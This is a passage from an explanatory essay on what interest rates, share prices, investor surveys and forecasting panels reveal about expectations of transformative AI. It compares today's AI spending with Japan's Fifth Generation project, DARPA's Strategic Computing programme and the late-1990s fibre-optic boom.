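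In Maresca's model, more saving doesn't push interest rates down as it normally would, because only owners of capital get a share of the AI. People will lend money instead of buying capital only if the interest makes up for losing that share. Maresca calculated first-year interest rates using two sets of forecasts for when AI arrives, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus. He assumed that growth would jump to 30% a year once AI arrived. Without any prospect of AI, the rate in his model would be about 2.8%.

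| Forecast used | How AI's labour is shared | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | Equally | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

In Maresca's model, every household saves more to get ahead of the others, but none gets ahead because they all do the same. They begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. Maresca admits that this is extreme, and nothing like it has happened, so the size of the predicted rates can't be taken seriously. A milder version of the motive might be real, since plenty of people buy shares in AI companies for fear of being left out.

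A year later the same economist reached the opposite conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a new paper in which he models households that differ from one another. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and yields on longer loans fall slightly.

Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who hold safe bonds may lose their wages. In r = ρ + γg, g is then the growth of the bondholders' own consumption. If they expect it to shrink by 1% a year, the earlier values of ρ and γ give an interest rate of zero, however fast everyone else is getting rich.

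Good news about AI could also lower yields in two other ways. Rich households save more of what they gain, so an AI boom that mostly enriches them could put much more money into safe assets. Or faster growth could raise tax revenue and make the government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron in The Two Cents, proposes this second explanation for the fall in yields. But if investors thought a US default had become less likely, the price of insurance against one should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

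These models greatly weaken the argument from low interest rates. Rates would be low if investors dismissed the idea of a singularity, but they might also be low if investors expected one that would mostly benefit other people. For the same reason, low bond yields don't contradict Wachter and Wachter, who use capital spending to infer a belief in large productivity gains. The managers who approve data centres and the savers who hold government bonds are different people.

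### Why the bond market might miss a singularity

Even if the textbook formula is right and some investors expect a singularity, they might not push interest rates up.

Few investors may hold that view. If investors with 5% of the money give the boom in the ten-year example an even chance, and everyone else gives it none, prices will roughly reflect a 2.5% chance. That adds about 0.2 percentage points to the ten-year rate. In March 2026 Halperin was still explaining why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

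Markets can be efficient without everyone agreeing. A few well-funded traders who knew better could correct prices by betting against long-term bonds. But the bet is dangerous. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2.5% to 5%, the price falls by 51%, and a trader who has bet against it makes a large profit. But if the yield first falls to 1.5%, the price rises by 34%. That could ruin a trader using borrowed money, even one who would be proved right years later. Borrowing nearly ruined Aschenbrenner's fund in July.

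A trader who bets on a singularity may also have little use for the winnings. If she expects extinction, she benefits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the profit. In a world of abundance, she would be paid but would hardly need the money. It would be more natural to borrow and spend now, but hardly anybody can borrow for 30 years at the government's rate to pay for things like holidays.

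People may also not behave according to the formula. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone may keep paying into a pension, because she can only prepare for a future in which she survives.

These objections make it more plausible that prices are wrong, but they don't show that they are. Someone who uses them to dismiss low rates as evidence against a near-term singularity can't then treat a rise in rates as proof that one is coming.

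### The rise in rates in autumn 2026

Inflation and government borrowing could explain the rise in interest rates in the autumn of 2026 without any change in what investors expect from AI. The yield on an ordinary bond includes compensation for inflation, so even under the formula, only a rise in inflation-protected yields would be evidence that investors had begun to take AI seriously. Governments also pay higher rates when they borrow more, and the United States has had to pay for a war with Iran and wants a much larger defence budget.

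AI spending can raise interest rates without anybody expecting a singularity. A company that sells bonds to build data centres, as Alphabet has, competes for savings with every other borrower. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has argued that this demand for capital will push up the long-run real rate, as will households saving less because they expect higher wages. He has raised his own estimate of that rate "modestly". Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will lower costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the asset manager PIMCO, also predicts that AI will lower rates for some years, even if it eventually raises growth.

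An earlier rise in interest rates suggests how hard it is to identify the cause. Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, which is the short-term real rate once temporary disturbances have passed, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four measures of this rate, all based on bond prices, within three-day windows around particular kinds of news.

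News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, and Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it. The natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI model releases, so AI news made the rise harder to explain. Christensen and Rudebusch call the result a puzzle, and warn that the period is short and that they may have chosen the wrong events. Investors may also learn about AI gradually, on days without a model release.

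Their data end in 2025, so they can't show what caused this autumn's rise. But if a full point remains mostly unexplained after six years, nobody can confidently attribute a few months' rise to AI. In the ten-year example, a 10% chance of a boom accounted for 0.8 points. The autumn rise could include the effect of a belief that strong, or no such effect at all.

### What share prices can reveal

Investors have bid up AI companies, and Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing. Share prices are still a worse guide than bonds to whether investors expect a singularity. A boom would raise future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate that investors use to discount those profits, which would reduce their value today.

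Suppose all companies' payouts grow with the economy for ever, and ignore risk. A dollar of yearly payout is then worth about 1 / (r − g). Since r = ρ + γg, that is

1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g).

When γ is 1, expected growth doesn't affect the ratio of share prices to payouts. With ρ at 1%, shares cost 100 times their payout whether growth is 2% or 20%. When γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% cuts the price from 33 times the payout to 9 times. When γ is below 1, faster growth raises prices. Chow and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether faster growth would raise or lower share prices, and that a risk of extinction would also lower them.

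Comparing companies' share prices is more promising. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected AGI, they would pay a lot for companies that own it or supply what it needs, and little for companies it could replace, especially those whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. If investors expected AGI to be deadly, they would want things they could enjoy soon and have little use for factories. But an ordinary AI boom would also raise chipmakers' share prices and lower those of companies whose work a chatbot can do. Some people may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, in which case high prices partly reflect that fear.

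The event studies give little evidence of what investors expect. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved in any clear way around model releases.

The loss of nearly $900 billion in share value after the October 2026 capex reports is stronger evidence of what investors expect. When a company spends $100 billion on data centres that investors think will bring in only $60 billion in today's money, it should lose $40 billion of value. If Fitzgerald's forecast is right, capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will total about $1.7 trillion over 2026 and 2027. To explain the whole loss this way, investors would have to believe that just over half of that spending would be wasted.

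That is a lot to decide in a few days, so other things must have contributed. Alphabet's profit and advertising sales, reported alongside its capex, disappointed investors, and the four companies had much less cash left over than a year earlier. Higher interest rates also make a data centre built now worth less to investors, because most of its profit is years away.

Investors who expected a singularity before 2030 are unlikely to have sold shares because companies were building too much computing capacity, since they would think companies should be building far more. The sale fits better with investors who treat data centres as an ordinary investment that may or may not make money. However, investors who expected AI to change the world would also have good reason to sell if they thought competition would pass nearly all the benefit to customers.

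### What investors and forecasters say when asked

Surveys measure investors' expectations directly, without inferring them from prices. In November 2025, Bank of America's monthly poll of fund managers found that more of them thought companies were investing too much than too little, by a margin of 20 percentage points. It was the first time in about 20 years that the poll had found this. However, the question covers all company investment, not just AI. A manager who thinks the spending is excessive may also keep the shares, because clients will leave if a rival fund does better, which is the same trap Cahn described for the cloud companies.

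Forecasting panels ask about AI directly, but the answers depend heavily on how general AI is defined. The main question on Metaculus is when a single system will pass a demanding conversation test against human judges, show general skill with robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests. In late July 2026, the median answer of about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. For a weaker version of general AI, the median was August 2028.

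The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. It uses a harder test for AGI, which must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers give a roughly 40% chance by 2050.

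One group's median date is 18 years earlier than the other's. The definitions must account for much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it. People choose to join Metaculus, and those who do may be unusually impressed by AI. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The Metaculus dates are hard to reconcile with bond prices if general AI is expected to bring explosive growth. Using an earlier set of Metaculus forecasts, Maresca's model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.66%, even when AI's labour was shared equally and nobody had a special reason to save. Björkegren puts the average yield on long-term US government bonds in 2023 and 2024 at around 4.25% before subtracting inflation.

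But a forecaster can expect general AI in 2032 without expecting explosive economic growth, and the Metaculus question on general AI doesn't mention growth. Another Metaculus question is about when world output will first rise by more than 30% in a single year. Andrews and Farboodi decided not to rely on it because so few people had answered. It had 144 participants by June 2026.

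## Earlier waves of spending on AI and networks

Three earlier waves of spending on computers and networks are over, so we can compare what their backers expected with what they got, which is not yet possible for today's forecasts about AI.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, after those based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The new machines would have many processors working at once and would use logic programming, in which programmers supply facts and rules and the machine works out the conclusions. The ministry hoped they would be as fast as a supercomputer and provide a foundation for later AI.

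The government spent roughly 55 billion yen, about $220 million at the 1982 exchange rate and $430 million at the 1992 rate. Researchers built working parallel computers and advanced logic programming, but the project failed commercially. Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy specialised ones.

Fear of the project led governments and companies elsewhere to spend more than Japan spent on it. Britain started its own research programme, Alvey, in 1984, and Sweden started a computer science institute in 1985. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the main American programme, describes the reaction of Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT. He said he "got on the horn and started screaming", and he wrote to the presidents of American computer companies. Partly because of his warnings, companies formed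 a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and invested $300 million in it over eight years. The US Defense Department spent another $1 billion on its programme.

Those two American efforts cost about three times as much as the Japanese one, even at the 1992 exchange rate. The British, Swedish and American programmes were all partly reactions to the same Japanese announcement, so an observer in 1985 would have been wrong to treat them as separate signs that thinking machines were near.

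### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds some of the Pentagon's riskiest research, ran the Strategic Computing programme from 1983 to 1993. The programme spent just over $1 billion, according to records that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. That was about $100 million a year, or 0.002% of American output at the time, so the programme was small despite its ambition.

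In the programme's published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), officials promised computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason. They expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years and chose three military uses to demonstrate the technology:

| Application | What DARPA wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | A scout that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h and report back | Cancelled, though research continued on Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab vehicles |
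| Pilot's associate | A computer that would help a pilot with flying, navigation and tactics as events unfolded | Cancelled after producing some useful parts |
| Battle management | A system to help naval commanders predict events and plan operations | The navy received two working systems |

The vehicle was to use an expert system, a program built from if-then rules that capture what human specialists know. DARPA thought the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and a computer that could apply 7,000 of them a second, while existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. To see where it was going, the vehicle would also need to process at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times as many as existing machines could.

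Budget cuts and technical failures both hurt Strategic Computing. Congress passed a law in 1985 to reduce the federal deficit. President Reagan protected his missile defence programme from the resulting cuts, so they fell harder on programmes such as Strategic Computing. Researchers also failed to find a method that could reliably turn millions of points of visual data into a picture of a scene, and they could not combine the parts of an expert system into one general program for many tasks. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, withdrew support from expert systems because they showed little promise. The office increasingly turned to faster computers for scientific calculation, and Strategic Computing ended quietly in June 1993.

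DARPA had also misjudged which technologies would succeed. In 1983 it called progress in expert systems perhaps "the most stunning" of recent advances. Roland and Shiman conclude that expert systems and computer vision were the greatest disappointments, while speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their goals.

Some of the work was still valuable. DARPA paid for a service that made chips from university researchers' designs, and helped bring computers with very large numbers of processors into practical use. Its DART planning program helped the armed forces organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters say DART alone repaid DARPA's spending on AI. Accounts differ on whether that means spending during Strategic Computing or over 30 years, so the claim is better treated as praise for DART than as a careful calculation.

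Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 27 years after DARPA's programme ended. Its cars drove on streets the company had already mapped, which is easier than crossing open country, and they relied heavily on machine learning instead of rules written by experts. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

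### Machine intelligence or an answer to Japan?

Robert Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, both believed in the research but disagreed about what to promise. Kahn thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for major advances, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers short of money. He hoped for machine intelligence but didn't think anyone could predict which applications would result or when. To him, that was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out.

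Cooper had to persuade Congress. He came to believe that the Japanese project was not a major threat, but Roland and Shiman say it gave him "a potent political lever" for raising money. He wanted the plan to include specific military uses and dates. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of his success in selling the programme in Washington to his willingness to name applications. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had a colleague rewrite the plan with more emphasis on military uses. Kahn agreed to add the dates on condition that the document named no author.

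To set those dates, Kahn asked experts for ambitious but realistic estimates of what their fields might achieve in five or ten years with enough money. The dates therefore reflected genuine technical opinion, but many of the experts belonged to the research community that DARPA funded, and they were describing what might be possible. Members of Congress could easily have mistaken their answers for forecasts. The Pentagon's current requests for AI and drones could be misread in the same way.

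The stated reason for the programme also changed more than the research did. In September 1982 Kahn justified the spending by citing competition with Japan, but by May 1983 his draft emphasised the Soviet Union instead. He evidently wanted the research done regardless of which rival he cited to get it funded.

DARPA could also spend heavily on projects that it expected to fail. Roland and Shiman put its failure rate at perhaps 85%. If 15% of projects succeed, DARPA breaks even when the value of a success is

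1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 times the cost of a project.

At those odds, DARPA would probably fail, but spending $1 billion on machine intelligence still made sense if success would be worth more than $6.7 billion.

### The fibre-optic boom

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Many in the industry believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told analysts that this growth proved fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

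At the time, Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, showed that the claim couldn't be true. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, started with the roughly 15 terabytes a month that the main American network carried at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in a year. Over six years, traffic would have grown by

16⁶ ≈ 17 million times.

Divided among 500 million users, that would have come to about 1.5 million bits a second each, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

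Traffic did double every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Before and after that, it roughly doubled every year, which would multiply it by 64 in six years. The US Commerce Department repeated the false claim in an April 1998 paper, writing that traffic was doubling every 100 days and naming the network company UUNET as its source. Odlyzko (2010) cites the paper in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. In another message three days later, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not the traffic on it.

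Capacity and traffic can grow at very different rates. On the link that carried data from the United States to Swiss universities, capacity grew by 165% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while traffic grew by 88%. Over those four and three-quarter years, the share of the link in use fell to

(1.88 / 2.65)^4.75 ≈ 20%

of its starting level. Some of this spare capacity was useful, because data moves faster on an uncrowded link. But when the network tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic grew faster only briefly. Building more capacity didn't create enough demand to fill it.

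Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, attribute the telecoms crash of 2000 to investors discovering that companies had built, or were building, far more capacity than they needed. Global Crossing, which owned undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, followed in July with more than $100 billion of assets on its books, the largest American bankruptcy until then. Accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse.

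Global Crossing failed even though its original forecast of demand, that traffic would double every year, was about right. It had also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits needed to lay undersea cables, but many entered the market, encouraged by the false growth figures.

In his talk *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko predicted that the industry would need a long time to absorb the surplus fibre. He expected other bottlenecks, such as home connections, to matter more. Home broadband and online video later brought much of the traffic the builders had hoped for, but many of the original investors had already lost their money. Level 3 survived the crash and bought Global Crossing in 2011.

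A simple example shows how an investor can be right about a technology and still lose. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 10% interest to build a network that can carry 64 times today's traffic. If traffic grows 16-fold every year, the network fills up in 18 months. If traffic doubles every year, that takes six years. If the company can't afford any payments before then, its debt grows to

1 × 1.1⁶ ≈ $1.77 billion.

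Suppose also that the cost of building a network halves every two years. By the time the traffic arrives, a rival can build the same network for $125 million and charge much lower prices. The company was right that people would need its network, but it probably can't repay its debt.

### What is different now

AI companies already have large sales, which neither the Fifth Generation project nor Strategic Computing had. But the network companies of the 1990s also had paying customers and fast-growing demand. Current AI sales show that people want the product, but they don't show that revenue will grow fast enough to pay for everything companies are building.

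Rapid growth in sales can also mislead people in the way that the traffic figures did. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate from October's level, in three years it would reach

$81 billion × 13³ ≈ $178 trillion a year,

which is more than last year's world output. Anthropic's computing contracts require much slower growth, of about 40% a year. But Global Crossing's experience shows that even a sensible forecast of demand may not protect a company if rivals force prices down. The same is true of the profit that the cloud companies' new equipment has to earn.

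Today's AI can also do much more than the systems DARPA funded in 1983. DARPA was paying for abilities it hoped researchers would invent, while Anthropic's customers are buying a product that already works. This makes a complete technical failure like that of the autonomous land vehicle much less likely, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do the work it still can't.

Taxpayers paid for the Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing, while lenders and shareholders paid for most of the fibre. Today, Alphabet has enough cash to survive an expensive mistake, but smaller data-centre companies that rely on loans have much less protection. If demand comes a few years later than expected, these companies and their lenders could suffer much as the fibre companies did.

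AI chips also lose their value sooner than fibre. Cables that nobody needed in 2001 could carry video ten years later, often with better equipment at each end, but surplus chips from 2026 will probably be obsolete long before they are ten years old. If companies are building too much, the buildings and power connections may still be useful later, but most of the money is going on equipment that won't last that long.

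### Why three cases can't give a base rate

All three of these waves disappointed many of the people who paid for them, but they don't show how often large investments in computing fail. They are well known partly because they went wrong. Someone who instead chose ARPANET, an earlier DARPA network that led to the internet, or Amazon's early investment in cloud computing would conclude that most such investments succeed.

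Three cases would be too few even if somebody had picked them at random. If half of all such waves succeeded, three in a row would fail

0.5³ = 12.5%

of the time. By the usual 95% standard in statistics, three failures can't rule out a success rate as high as 63%. And because the Fifth Generation project helped to bring about Strategic Computing, the two aren't fully independent. If they count as one case, the limit rises to 78%.

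It is also hard to say which cases were failures, because the answer depends on whose goals are counted. Strategic Computing didn't produce machine intelligence, but it advanced speech recognition. The fibre boom ruined many investors but gave the public a cheaper internet.

The fibre companies expected internet traffic to grow, and DARPA was trying to build useful military systems. Neither plan depended on machines that could improve themselves. Lenders to data centres can learn a lot from Global Crossing about debt, competition and timing, but its bankruptcy is hardly evidence about whether a singularity is near.
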